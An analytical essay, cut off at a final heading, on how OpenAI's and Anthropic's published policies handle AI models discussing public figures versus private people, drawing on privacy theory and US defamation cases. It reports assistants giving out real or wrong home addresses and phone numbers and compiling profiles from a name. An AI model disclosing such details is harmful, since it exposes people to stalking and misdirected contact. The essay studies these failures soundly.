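# Public figures and private individuals in AI assistant policies on discussing named people

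## What happens when someone asks an assistant about a named person

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are chat programs built on large language models, which learn to generate text from very large amounts of existing text. People use them much as they use search engines, including to look up other people. Their developers generally let them answer more freely about public figures than about private individuals. A public figure is someone whose office, power or sought prominence gives others a legitimate interest in some of their conduct, while a private individual has no public role relevant to the question. An assistant often has to decide which group a person belongs to from little more than a name.

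A user might ask an assistant, "What can you tell me about [name]?" If the person is a senator, a good answer is long and covers votes, committee posts, campaign money and old controversies. An assistant that declined would fail a voter. If the person is a school board member, parents have good reason to ask how she voted on the budget and what she said at the last meeting, but much of the information about her online may concern her job, marriage or house. If the person is the user's neighbor, he may have no public role, and the address, age and list of relatives that a search turns up are roughly what a stalker would want.

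Repeating whatever is publicly available works for a senator but exposes a private neighbour. Requiring consent before discussing anyone would protect the neighbour, but it would also let the senator block scrutiny. Neither rule helps much with a school board member, because the assistant has to decide which facts about her to discuss, as well as whether she is a public figure.

### Where the answer comes from

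An assistant can draw on what its model learned in training, a live web search, or material the user supplies. What can go wrong depends heavily on the source.

How much a model retains about a person from training depends heavily on how much is written about them on the web. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, tested 15 models on facts about 200 individuals. For each fact, he compared the probability a model assigned to the true value with those it assigned to false alternatives, using several wordings of the same prompt. Models favoured the true values more for people with a larger web presence, and larger models retained more. A model has therefore probably retained some detail about a senator, but probably not about a user's neighbour.

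The model may still answer questions about the neighbour. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, asked five models about 30 computer science researchers who had consented to the study, giving only a full name and main affiliation. Without web search, DeepSeek V3 answered every time and made about three claims per person, none of them correct. GPT-4o declined 10 percent of the time and also got nothing right. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached about 7 percent accuracy and declined 70 percent of the time. When a model relies on training alone, the risk to people of modest prominence seems to be mostly that it will invent facts about them.

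With search and step-by-step reasoning switched on, 92 percent of the facts GPT-4o gave were correct, though two other models in the same setup stayed at 5 percent or below. The refusals also disappeared. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro declined 70 percent of requests without search and none with it, so it stopped refusing once it could find real information. Chen and colleagues chose researchers because their public records are unusually full, and the models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages don't show current rates for ordinary people.

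Dagens' *Grok accused of revealing home addresses of ordinary people* reports that the news site Futurism gave Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures, each with the word "address". Grok returned a correct, current home address for ten of them and an outdated one for seven more. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests. But *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) describes what happened when the journalist Matt Novak asked five assistants for his own phone number. Grok refused, while ChatGPT supplied a real number he no longer used, apparently taken from a PDF of a records request he had filed with a US agency in 2016. These tests are small and informal, but they suggest that people cannot predict from an assistant's brand what it will give out about them.

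The remaining source is material the user provides, such as an email thread, a screenshot of a group chat or a spreadsheet of names. It may include information about the neighbour that no website holds. The user often has a good reason for sharing it, such as wanting help answering his letter about a fence, and refusing to discuss him would be silly. The danger is that the assistant may disclose something he told one person to someone else, especially when it acts as an agent that sends messages or fills in forms. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for information that concerns several people at once, cites earlier work in which leading models leaked private information in more than a quarter of interactions.

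### Disclosure and false statement

An answer can harm the named person by revealing something true that they had reason to keep private, or by stating something false that damages their reputation. The legal scholar Daniel Solove listed these harms separately in *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2005), an influential classification of privacy problems. cyberwar.nl's *A Taxonomy of Privacy (Solove, 2005)* collects his definitions. "Disclosure" means revealing truthful information that affects how others judge a person's character, and "distortion" means spreading false or misleading information about them.

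The distinction between falsehood and exposure matters because they need different remedies. Better fact-checking prevents a false claim that the neighbour has a criminal conviction. It doesn't protect him from the disclosure of a real bankruptcy, since a more accurate answer only makes the exposure more certain. The senator has less right than the neighbour to keep true facts about her conduct in office private, but a fabricated bribery charge can hurt her at least as badly. An assistant that treats "public figure" as permission to be less careful therefore confuses the harm of exposure with the harm of falsehood.

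A single answer can also be false about one person and disclose another person's information. When the journalist Matt Novak asked ChatGPT for another number for Matt Novak in California, it gave the number of a different man with the same name.

### Public facts joined into one profile

Combining public information about someone can reveal more than any single source does, a risk that is missed by the common defence that the information was already public. Suppose a running club posts a neighbour's race times, a school newsletter names his children, a property register gives his address, and his own holiday photos carry dates. Each page is fairly harmless on its own, but a stranger who reads them all can work out where the family lives and when the house is empty.

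Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, argues that ten people who each glimpse the contents of a shopping cart on a different day are not equivalent to one party who records the contents on all ten days and keeps the record. She also considers new facts inferred from existing data. The retailer Target, for example, worked out from purchase records which customers were pregnant. Firms usually reason that anyone allowed to hold the purchase records may also hold the conclusions drawn from them. Nissenbaum argues that a conclusion must meet the norms for its own kind of information, so the norms for information about pregnancy still apply when someone infers a pregnancy from purchases of vitamins and toiletries.

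Assistants make it quick and easy to join separate facts about a person. Chen and colleagues built an agent that starts from a name and an affiliation, searches, reads, and uses each new fact to form the next query. Running on GPT-4o, it found about 70 facts per person in a little over five minutes, 92 percent of them correct. Human experts took about 18 minutes and found 15, all correct. The neighbour used to be protected largely because nobody would bother to spend an afternoon researching him, and assistants have mostly removed that protection.

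The same researchers surveyed 60 people, who rated a profile synthesised from many sources as more invasive than inferences from a single text. But respondents differed widely on whether investigating public information violates privacy at all. Both reactions are understandable, and both are consistent with Solove's scheme, which treats combining facts as a separate problem. The law-school handout *A Taxonomy of Privacy* lists aggregation under information processing, and disclosure and distortion under information dissemination.

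### Contextual integrity

The theory that best explains why a public fact can still be out of place is contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum introduced in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). On her account privacy is neither secrecy nor control. It is the appropriate flow of personal information, and a flow is appropriate when it follows the legitimate norms of the social setting it belongs to, such as medicine, school, friendship or politics. Describing a flow takes five parameters:

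- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information passes (with consent, in confidence, because the law requires it, for money)

A description of an information flow is ambiguous if it omits any of Nissenbaum's parameters, such as the subject's role. In one of her examples, citizens assume that government officials do not know how they voted in an election, while constituents expect to see how their representatives vote. The information is of much the same type in both cases, but the subject's role differs. This difference reasonably explains why people can ask about a senator's voting record when it would be improper to ask about a neighbour's ballot.

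A test case from *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) illustrates the parameters. A coworker knows that Jordan has a chronic health condition, and someone asks the coworker about Jordan's health. The sender is the coworker, the subject is Jordan, the type of information is medical, and the transmission principle is consent, because Jordan has explicitly agreed to the sharing. The test then changes only the recipient, who may be a consulting specialist, a family member, an employer, a stranger, or a journalist. Telling the specialist helps with Jordan's treatment, and few would object. An employer might deny Jordan a promotion because of the condition, so one would want to know whether Jordan had the employer in mind when agreeing. A journalist may pass the information on to thousands of people.

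An assistant in the coworker's place can identify the type of information, and often the subject, but it usually can't check who the recipient is. A user who claims to be Jordan's doctor could be anyone. The transmission principle is hardly easier to check. Novak told Claude that Matt Novak had once given him the number and he had forgotten it. Claude still refused, which seems right because a stalker could type the same sentence. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) suggests that models handle this poorly. In its simulated conversations about Social Security numbers, bank account numbers and home addresses, all four models tested gave the information to the wrong person as well as to people entitled to it.

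Nissenbaum presumes in favour of established norms but lets a new practice override them after comparing the interests at stake, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Medical confidentiality is justified under this comparison because patients who fear exposure lie to their doctors or stay away, but it can be overridden when health officials need to trace an infection. Norms also change over time. Novak recalls that American cities once delivered a book of nearly everyone's phone number and address to every home, and hardly anyone thought it strange.

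The main objection to contextual integrity is that careful people can apply it and still disagree. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (Diamantis, 2025) describes a procedure for evaluating new technologies that begins by finding a similar older setting, as when scholars compared search engines with public libraries. An assistant resembles a reference librarian, but also a gossip, a newspaper and a private detective, and the choice of comparison largely determines the answer. Nissenbaum had already argued in 2019 that an evaluation can do without an older counterpart if it maps the flow of information and then weighs interests, values and purposes directly, but this weighing leaves just as much room for dispute. Diamantis fears that in court the flexibility would favour well-funded companies over individuals. A similar worry applies outside court, where the company that builds the assistant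 also picks the comparison. The theory is still useful for showing what an assistant would need to find out before answering, but it is much less useful for deciding what the answer should be.

### How an assistant differs from a newspaper or a court

Newspapers and courts have long experience of deciding what to say about named people, but their habits may not all suit an assistant, which works under different conditions. A reporter with a story about the school board member usually has hours or days, can call her for comment, and publishes a text that she can read and dispute. A court takes months and hears both sides. An assistant answers in seconds, has heard only from the person asking, and shows the answer only to that person, so the school board member does not learn that anyone asked.

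A named person also has few ways to correct errors. *mimeo* (2026) describes a toolkit for turning experts' public writing into profiles that AI agents can use. The paper acknowledges that the toolkit has no process for a named person to review, correct or remove a profile, and that a model-written summary can look more authoritative than its sources. On 20 questions with a documented answer, profiles written from the model's memory attributed the wrong position to the expert between one and four times. These experts had a substantial public record, and errors would presumably be more common for a private individual with only a few web pages about them.

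Although each answer may have a single reader, an assistant answers a very large number of people and can repeat the same error in unrelated conversations. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reports that a Spanish engineer received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months, after the two assistants gave his personal number to customers of various pharmacies and shops. No newspaper had printed the mistake, so none could print a correction, and he found out only because his phone kept ringing.

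Scale matters even when the assistant's answer is correct. A friend who tells someone where a neighbour lives is judging that one person, but an assistant that cannot tell its users apart is in effect setting a rule for everyone who types the same words. If 999 of every thousand people who ask for the neighbour's address want to return a parcel and one wants to hurt him, the rule has to be acceptable even though that one person gets the same answer as the rest.

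## What the published policies say about public and private people

Developers write such rules in usage policies, which set out what people may do with a product, and in model specifications, which set out how the model should respond. Either can be violated without the other, as when a user misuses an answer the model was right to give, or when a model departs from its specification though the user has done nothing wrong.

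Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), effective from 12 November 2026, applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including people who chat with Claude and firms that have built apps on it. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the policy part of a contract with each individual user. Anthropic can warn people who break the policy, limit their access or close their accounts. Its automatic safeguards also block some outputs, but the company notes that a block does not by itself mean the user has violated the policy.

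OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of instructions to the model, many followed by a sample request, a reply that OpenAI considers compliant and one or more replies that it marks as violations. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the document its formal framework for model behaviour and says it is partly a target, not a claim that the models already behave this way perfectly. ChatGPT seems to have missed that target when it gave Novak the phone number of another man with the same name.

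OpenAI also has usage policies, and Anthropic also publishes a constitution that describes how it wants Claude to think and act. Claude may therefore have guidance on a point that Anthropic's Usage Policy doesn't cover.

### OpenAI's privacy rule

The Model Spec's privacy rule starts with a general ban on giving out private or sensitive details about anyone, even details that can be found online. It mentions public figures in one sentence, under which the model should be willing to share facts about them that are "generally public and unlikely to cause harm through disclosure". The rule does not define a public figure or list what counts as private or sensitive, which OpenAI leaves partly to context.

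A fact about a public figure has to meet both conditions. A famous actor's home address may be widely available online, which makes it generally public, but repeating it could help a stalker find the actor. Some refusals are also wrong under this wording, because OpenAI wants the assistant to be able to share any fact that meets both conditions.

OpenAI gives this rule its highest level of authority, called root, so neither users nor companies that build on its models can override it. For example, a firm selling background checks could not turn the rule off by telling the model that all the firm's customers are licensed investigators.

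OpenAI also classes sensitive personal data as restricted content, along with instructions for making weapons. The model may handle restricted content only when the user has supplied it and wants it translated, summarised or otherwise transformed. OpenAI allows no exception for informational or historical purposes, or for a good cause. This seems to conflict with the statement that privacy depends on context, unless context determines whether a fact is private and the asker's reasons cannot change that. On that reading, the assistant would refuse to give out a mayor's personal mobile number even to a reporter with an excellent reason to call. This disadvantages the reporter, but the assistant cannot verify that she is one.

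The wording discussed here dates from 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists a rule headed "Protect people's privacy" in the first draft, from May 2024. Since October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* have announced two revisions to the Model Spec. The revision of 18 December 2025 added principles for users under 18. The revision of 18 August 2026 expanded the guidance on teenagers, clarified how assistants should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Neither announcement lists a change to the privacy rule, but both mention unspecified small edits, so the current wording may differ in detail.

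### The mayor, the estate agents and the Acme staff

OpenAI's examples explain the rule better than its general wording does. In one, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address. The assistant should give the contact details of the mayor's office, and OpenAI marks it as a violation to refuse on the grounds that private information stays private even for public figures. The user then asks for the mayor's personal mobile number. The assistant should decline this request, but offer the office details and help with getting in touch through official channels. The two requests are about the same public figure and differ only in the type of information.

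Another user wants a list of estate agents who specialise in residential property in Plano, Texas. The compliant reply names agents with a strong online presence and gives their contact information, even though few estate agents are public figures in any ordinary sense. OpenAI treats refusing in order to protect "private individuals" as a violation. It doesn't explain why, but it labels the example as being about self-employed businesses and services, and the likely reason is that agents publish their numbers so that strangers will call.

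In the third example, a user who says they want to discuss a business partnership with a company called Acme asks for a list of all its employees, with their emails, home addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and credit card information. The assistant should refuse to share the addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and card details, even if they have leaked online, and suggest another way to approach the company. A flat refusal is a violation, since the user's stated goal is harmless.

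OpenAI also marks as a violation a reply in which the assistant plans to collect everything by scraping LinkedIn for names, guessing each person's work email and seeing which messages bounce, and looking up homes in Chicago's property records. Several of these sources are public, so the example amounts to a warning against combining public facts into profiles. The compliant reply doesn't mention email addresses, although the user asked for them, so it is unclear whether the assistant could give out a single work email, such as that of Acme's head of sales.

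Public status matters less in the examples than the rule's wording suggests. The assistant shares an estate agent's number but withholds a mayor's. Each decision depends on whether the person, or their office, has made the information available for strangers to use. On Nissenbaum's account, the cases would differ in the type of information and the condition under which it was released, neither of which requires estimating how famous anyone is.

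Public status plays no part in another example, which OpenAI gives under its exception for transforming content. If a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet with each person's name, class year and phone number, the assistant should produce it. OpenAI argues that someone who already has the material gains little from having it reformatted, and that many other tools could do the job. The assistant may not add anything, so it could not look up a number missing from the directory. It also may not fetch restricted material from a link the user provides.

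The argument works well for a directory but less well for some other tasks that OpenAI counts as transformations, which include summarising and classifying. Suppose a user uploads three years of messages from a residents' group and asks for a summary of everything one neighbour wrote. The user already had every message but probably hadn't worked out when the neighbour usually travels. A summary can give the user new information like this, which is the same problem as combining public web pages.

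All of these examples concern contact details, identity numbers or financial account details, rather than an illness, an affair, an old debt or a criminal conviction, where it matters much more whether someone is a public figure. The condition about harm is also harder to apply to such facts. Reporting that a minister took bribes harms the minister, and if that harm counted, the rule would shield politicians from the questions voters most need to ask. OpenAI presumably has stalking and fraud in mind. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* contrasts detailed instructions for violating personal privacy, which the model should never give, with politically sensitive questions, which it should answer thoughtfully. But the privacy rule itself does not distinguish harm to a person's safety from deserved harm to their reputation.

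The rule tells the model to support personal data with citations when possible, but OpenAI addresses false claims mainly elsewhere. It lists inaccurate and damaging information about a person as an example of an execution error, a mistake the model makes while trying to do what the user wants, and says that expressing uncertainty and avoiding factual errors can reduce the damage. This guidance does not distinguish between public figures and private individuals, so the same standard of accuracy applies to both.

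### Anthropic's clauses on purpose, consent and kind of data

The term "public figure" does not appear in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. Its clauses on personal information depend instead on the user's purpose, whether the person has agreed, and the kind of data. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company rewrote the policy mostly to clarify existing rules, drawing partly on new patterns of misuse in surveillance.

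Three of them stand under the heading on privacy and identity rights:

- Users may not violate privacy rights as the applicable laws define them, for instance by sharing personal information without consent.
- Users may not gather, ask for or misuse someone's private information without permission. Anthropic's examples include health data, biometrics, confidential material and contact details that are not public.
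- Users may not combine personal data from several sources into profiles for sale, licensing or disclosure to third parties without the awareness and agreement of the people profiled, when this serves another use that the policy prohibits.

The answer under the first clause depends on the law. Privacy law in many places distinguishes between public and private people, so the distinction can still affect Anthropic's users indirectly, in ways that vary by country.

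The third clause seems best suited to the problem of combined public facts, but its conditions limit it considerably. It does not cover someone who profiles a neighbour out of curiosity and shows nobody, because no third party receives the profile. It covers even a company selling profiles only if the company does so "in furtherance of use prohibited under this Usage Policy", so it depends on some other prohibition.

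A separate section on surveillance prohibits tracking a person's location, movements, online activities, communications or associations without consent, including by analysing previously collected data. It also prohibits compiling dossiers on people, or unmasking anonymous posters, in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. Users may not have a model score people for trustworthiness or social behaviour without telling them or getting their consent.

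These prohibitions have no exception for people in public office, so read literally, they protect a senator as fully as a neighbour. A voter who asks Claude every Monday to summarise what her senator posted during the week is monitoring someone's online activities without his consent. A voter who asks for a ranking of the mayoral candidates by honesty is asking for trustworthiness scores. Anthropic would be unlikely to suspend anyone for either request, but these voters are relying on the company's good sense.

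The nearest thing to an exception for public figures is an exemption for journalism, listed at the end of the surveillance section with exemptions for content moderation, legal research and analysis that people have agreed to. It depends on what the user is doing, not on whether the subject is a public or private person. It doesn't apply if the journalism serves one of the prohibited purposes, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers a reporter who tracks a minister's meetings with lobbyists. It also applies only to the surveillance section. The privacy section bans collecting health data without permission and has no matching exemption for a reporter investigating whether a head of government is hiding a serious illness.

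One section of Anthropic's policy bans deceptive or misleading information about any person. The section on democratic processes adds protections for people in public roles. Users may not create content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate or official, or spread false or misleading information about candidates.

The policy also covers some decisions that an employer or landlord might make about a private individual after looking them up. If a landlord uses Claude to recommend rejecting a rental application, a qualified person must review the recommendation, and the applicant must be told that AI was involved. Anthropic exempts research and summaries that stop short of a recommendation. A landlord who only asks Claude what is online about an applicant, and then decides alone, doesn't have to tell the applicant anything under these requirements.

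### The same requests under both documents

Anthropic's clauses give the same results for most of OpenAI's examples, though Anthropic doesn't discuss them. The Toronto mayor's office number and the estate agents' numbers are public contact details, while the mayor's mobile number is not. Collecting the home addresses and Social Security numbers of Acme's staff would mean gathering private information without permission. For contact details, a policy that never mentions public figures can therefore give much the same results as one that does.

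The alumni directory shows how the two kinds of document serve different purposes. OpenAI tells its model to assume that the user has the right to share the file and make the spreadsheet. Under Anthropic's policy, whether the use is acceptable depends on what the user does with the spreadsheet. A volunteer organising a reunion would be using the numbers as the alumni expected, while someone who sold the spreadsheet to a telemarketer would probably be misusing private information. The task is the same in both cases and the request often doesn't show its purpose, so Anthropic would have to catch the seller through monitoring or a complaint. OpenAI also leaves some misuse to measures outside the model, such as watching for unusual activity.

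The two policies also seem to differ on leaked medical files. OpenAI's exception for transforming content appears to let a reporter upload such a file and have the model translate it, even though the model could not look up the same facts for her. Anthropic's ban on collecting health data without permission has no such exception, so the reporter might be in breach before Claude processes the file.

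The school board member is a harder case than any of these people. Neither document treats her vote on the budget as private, so a parent can ask about it whether or not she is a public figure. OpenAI's rule protects her home address whatever her status. But her status matters if the parent asks whether she has ever been bankrupt. Bankruptcy filings are court records in the United States, and someone who helps run a school district's finances might reasonably expect the question. If she counts as a public figure, OpenAI's model has to decide whether the fact is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. If she doesn't, it may well have to treat the bankruptcy as sensitive and decline to answer, even though the record is online.

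Under Anthropic's policy, the parent is probably free to ask, because a court record is hardly private information. The exception is if he wants to use the answer to humiliate or harass her, and Claude can seldom know his motive.

### What the documents leave out

The difficult cases involve people who did not choose publicity, who are no longer well known, or who share a name with someone else. The table compares the two documents on these cases.

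| Question | OpenAI: privacy section of the Model Spec, October 2025 | Anthropic: Usage Policy, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the term "public figure" used? | Yes | No |
| Is the term defined? | No | No |
| Relatives of public people | Silent | Silent |
| People known for one news event | Silent | Silent |
| Passage of time | Silent | Silent |
| Pseudonyms | Silent | Bans unmasking people in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them |
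| People who share a name | Silent | Silent |

General rules still apply to everyone in the table. A senator's daughter has the same claim as anyone else to keep her health records private, and OpenAI's preference for citations might help a user notice that an answer has mixed up two people. But neither text specifies whether her mother's job makes the daughter more open to discussion, or whether a man who was in the news for a week in 2009 is still a public figure.

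A company may also have a position that it hasn't published. OpenAI acknowledges that the public version of the Model Spec may omit some details, and it refers to confidential internal policies. Its models may therefore follow a definition of "public figure" that nobody outside the company has seen. Such a definition would help the models to be consistent, but a person trying to work out what ChatGPT will tell strangers about her couldn't read it.

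### Whether to define the term

The best argument for leaving "public figure" undefined is that public status depends on the question. The school board member is a public person when a parent asks about the budget and a private one when he asks about her divorce. A list of offices would have to put her in one group for all purposes, so the assistant might discuss too much of her life or refuse to discuss her work. A threshold based on followers or press mentions would be easier to apply, but it would treat a teenager in a viral video as more public than a judge. A model that can weigh the details of a request may do better than either test, and it can also respond to unforeseen situations.

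However, OpenAI's reasons for including default instructions in the Model Spec are also a good argument for defining "public figure" in writing. OpenAI grants that an assistant could in theory derive many answers from general principles, but says that doing so on the fly is impractical for a model and makes its behaviour harder for people to predict. If the model decides afresh in every conversation who counts as a public figure, two parents who ask about the same bankruptcy in slightly different words may get different answers. In a section on fairness, OpenAI also instructs its models to apply the same standards across similar situations, which is difficult when the standard is unwritten.

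When the boundary between public and private people is undefined, the person being discussed bears most of the uncertainty. A user who gets an unhelpful refusal can rephrase the question or try another assistant. A school board member can't see how the model classified her, so she can't dispute the classification, and she doesn't know what conduct would change it.

Worked examples would help more than a one-sentence definition. If OpenAI defined public figures as people whose conduct is partly of legitimate interest to others, the school board member would qualify in some respects, but it would still be unclear whether her bankruptcy is one of them. OpenAI already has a format for worked examples. It could add one in which a parent asks about a school board member's bankruptcy and another in which he asks about her divorce, with the compliant reply to each. This would keep the flexibility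 that a definition might reduce and give local officials some idea of what to expect.

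## Who counts as public, semi-public or private

US courts have had to define who counts as public or private, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't do. Since 1964, what a person must prove to win a US defamation case, which concerns a false statement that damaged their reputation, has depended partly on whether they are public or private. Judges have therefore had to explain why a football coach counts as public and a well-connected Chicago lawyer doesn't. Neither developer's document uses the courts' categories, so applying them to an assistant is an argument by analogy.

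### Public officials, public figures and everyone else

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974) sets out the main categories and recounts the cases that led to them, starting with *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The newspaper had run a political advertisement supporting civil rights demonstrations in Alabama, and a police commissioner sued over its errors about the local police. Under Alabama law, the newspaper's only defence was to prove that what it had printed was true, however careful it had been. The Court feared that critics who had to guarantee every fact would keep quiet, so it ruled that a public official cannot recover damages for a false statement about his official conduct unless he proves "actual malice".

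Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or showed reckless disregard for whether it was. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with spite. The Court later explained that a reckless publisher is one who in fact had serious doubts about the truth. Carelessness is not enough. The Court did not consider the Times reckless for failing to check the advertisement against stories in its own files. A newspaper that accuses a senator of bribery because a reporter misread a document would probably win, but it could lose if the editor suspected the document was forged and printed the story anyway.

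In Rosenblatt v. Baer (1966), the Court held that public officials include "at the very least" government employees who have, or appear to the public to have, substantial responsibility for or control over government affairs. A police chief clearly qualifies and a filing clerk presumably doesn't, but the wording sets only a minimum, so the status of many employees between them is unclear.

Curtis Publishing v. Butts (1967) and a companion case extended the rule beyond government officials. The Saturday Evening Post had accused Wally Butts, a University of Georgia coach, of conspiring to fix a football game. The Associated Press had misreported what the former general Edwin Walker did during a campus riot. Neither man was a public official, since a private alumni association paid Butts and Walker had left the Army, but a majority of the justices still required actual malice. Chief Justice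 Earl Warren described public figures as people "intimately involved in the resolution of important public questions" or famous enough to shape events that concern society at large.

A libel suit by the lawyer Elmer Gertz then tested how far the rule reached. Gertz represented the family of a youth whom a Chicago policeman had shot dead. In 1969 *American Opinion*, the magazine of the anti-communist John Birch Society, published an article that called him a "Leninist", implied that he had a criminal record and accused him of framing the policeman. The managing editor had not tried to check any of this. Gertz still lost in the lower courts, which required him to prove actual malice because the article concerned a matter of public interest. Several justices had taken the same approach in Rosenbloom v. Metromedia (1971).

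The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that approach and ordered a new trial. It objected that a private individual would have almost no remedy whenever the topic was important, and that judges would have to decide which topics were. Instead it sorted people by their own part in public life:

- An all-purpose public figure has such pervasive fame, power or influence that he or she is public in every context.
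- A limited-purpose public figure has entered, or been drawn into, a particular public controversy and is public only for a limited range of issues.
- A private individual is neither of these, nor a public official. States may let private individuals win on weaker proof than actual malice, as long as the publisher was at fault in some way.

The words "drawn into" leave room for involuntary public figures, though the Court thought that truly involuntary cases must be very rare.

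### Answering back and accepting the risk

The Court's argument for treating public people differently has roughly this form:

1. Public officials and public figures usually have better access to channels of communication, so they can correct a falsehood more effectively than private individuals can.
2. By seeking office or prominence, they have accepted closer scrutiny and a greater risk that people will say false things about them.
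3. A person who is less vulnerable to a harm, and who accepted the risk of it, has a weaker claim to compensation.
4. The law may therefore require more proof from public people than from private ones.

The Court considered acceptance of the risk the more important reason, and conceded that a reply seldom undoes the damage. It preferred broad rules because weighing each case separately would make the results unpredictable. It accepted that its reasons would not hold for everyone the rules covered, but still allowed the press to assume that public officials and public figures had voluntarily accepted the risk.

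Suppose a woman has two million followers for her videos about restoring furniture. If a newspaper prints a false story about her, she can reply within minutes, possibly to more people than read the story. Replying to an assistant would be much harder, because it may have made the false claim in a private conversation with a landlord who has never watched her videos and wouldn't see her correction. She has also accepted some risk, but mostly of comments on her work and her sponsors. Her videos are weak grounds for inferring that she accepted questions about her divorce.

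Suppose a man wins an uncontested seat on a rural water board and has no social media accounts. He has little way to answer public criticism except by speaking at a meeting that six people attend. But he stood for office and helps decide what every household in the district pays for water, so he has accepted scrutiny of those decisions, even if he never expected much of it.

For an assistant, then, whether a person accepted the risk matters far more than whether they can answer back. A follower count mostly measures the ability to answer back. The Court considered that the weaker reason, and it gives little protection against a claim made in someone else's chat. An assistant that relied on follower counts would treat the furniture restorer as public in every respect and the water board member as private.

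### The broader European definition

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Right to privacy* (1998), also called Resolution 1165, defines public figures much more broadly, as people who hold public office or use public resources and, more generally, everyone who plays a part in public life. The fields it lists include politics, sport, the arts and the economy. The Assembly, which consists of members of national parliaments, took up the subject after Diana, Princess of Wales, died in an accident in 1997.

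This definition doesn't require fame or involvement in a controversy. Gertz would very likely have met it, since he had led civic groups and published books. The definition doesn't strictly require choice either, because the Assembly wrote that people hold their position in society "in many cases by choice". Read literally, the phrase about public resources would cover a tenant in public housing, which the Assembly almost certainly didn't intend.

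A broad definition of a public figure does less harm under Resolution 1165 than it would in American defamation law. In the United States, a public figure cannot win a defamation case by proving only ordinary carelessness. Under the resolution, public figures must accept more pressure on their privacy but keep their right to it. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe gave privacy and free expression equal value, and said that certain facts about the private lives of public figures, particularly politicians, may be of legitimate interest to voters. An assistant that applied the American consequences to everyone who meets the European definition would leave a very large number of people less protected.

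### Why true facts need a separate argument

The American categories determine how much a person must prove after someone has published a falsehood about them. An assistant deciding whether to mention a mayor's treatment for depression faces a different problem, because the fact may be true. In Time, Inc. v. Hill (1967), a case about a state law on unwanted publicity, the U.S. Supreme Court required proof of a knowing or reckless falsehood whether or not the plaintiff was famous, so it did not treat the categories as a general measure of privacy.

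Public figures' ability to respond publicly doesn't justify disclosing true information about them. A mayor can hold a press conference to deny a false claim that he took a bribe, but if he has depression, a press conference about it would only tell more people. Public figures' acceptance of scrutiny is a better justification, though it doesn't explain why anyone should have the information.

The missing premise is that some roles give a person power over others or a claim to their trust, and those people can't judge how well the person performs the role without true information about it. Someone who takes on such a role can reasonably expect them to look for that information. Facts that bear on the role are therefore open to discussion, while other facts about the person are as protected as anyone else's. The Court made a similar point when it wrote that the public's interest extends to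 "anything which might touch on an official's fitness for office". It was discussing false statements, but voters need true information about fitness at least as much.

Fewer people count as public under this argument than under the defamation cases. It applies easily to the water board member, who has power but no fame, and less easily to a film star, whose audience can judge her acting without knowing much about her.

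### Five semi-public people

A semi-public person has a public role in a limited setting. The term doesn't appear in Gertz, but the plaintiff is a good example. He had served briefly on the Chicago mayor's housing committees, held posts in professional organisations and written about the law. The U.S. Supreme Court described him as "well known in some circles", but none of the prospective jurors had heard of him, and the Court treated him as a private individual. The classifications below apply the Court's reasoning to other people and don't report actual rulings.

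The head teacher of a state school controls a budget, hires staff and can exclude a child. She would probably meet the Rosenblatt test, because parents see her as in charge of a public service. The head of a private school may have as much power over children, but she isn't a government employee. Families have the same reason to ask how either woman handles bullying, much as readers had the same interest in a football coach whether a university or an alumni association paid him. Both heads can write to every parent, though a duty of confidentiality may prevent them from explaining why they excluded a pupil.

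A restaurant owner invites the public in, so customers can fairly ask about hygiene inspections or a dispute over his licence. Serving meals probably wouldn't make him a limited-purpose public figure under Gertz, because he isn't trying to influence a public controversy, but leading a campaign against a ban on outdoor tables might. The European definition could include him even without the campaign, because he has a role in the economy. If he lives above the restaurant, an assistant still has to give out the address customers need, but it should not mention that he lives there.

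A mid-level civil servant, such as a planning officer who reviews applications for house extensions, is harder to classify. She follows policies that other people wrote, but an applicant who gets a refusal with her signature on it will naturally think she made the decision. Under the Rosenblatt wording, that appearance counts toward treating her as public. But she took a salaried job without seeking attention, and her employer may not let her speak to reporters. The applicant can reasonably ask what she decided and on what grounds. If he objects to the policy itself, an assistant would do better to point him to the official who set it.

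Academics resemble Gertz most closely. A professor of tax law publishes her work so that others can criticise it, and anyone may ask an assistant what is wrong with it. If she campaigns for a wealth tax, she enters a controversy, and people can also ask who funds her research. Her marriage remains private in either case. Her many staff pages, papers and conference programmes can make her look more public than she is. The computer scientists whom Chen and colleagues studied had unusually full online records because of their profession, and those records aren't evidence of power or fame.

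A fitness influencer with 8,000 followers seeks attention as deliberately as a film star. The Court mentioned both the vigour and the success with which public figures seek attention, and she seeks it vigorously but with little success. If she sells a diet plan, her followers have good reason to ask about her qualifications and who pays her. She may also have told her followers about a miscarriage. If an assistant tells a prospective employer about it, the information reaches a different recipient, which on Nissenbaum's account may make sharing it inappropriate.

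For each of these people, a fairly specific group has a legitimate interest in a fairly specific set of facts. An assistant usually can't check whether someone asking about the head teacher has a child at her school, but it can tell whether the question is about bullying or her marriage, so in practice it has to rely on the subject of the question.

### A split, a scale or a subject

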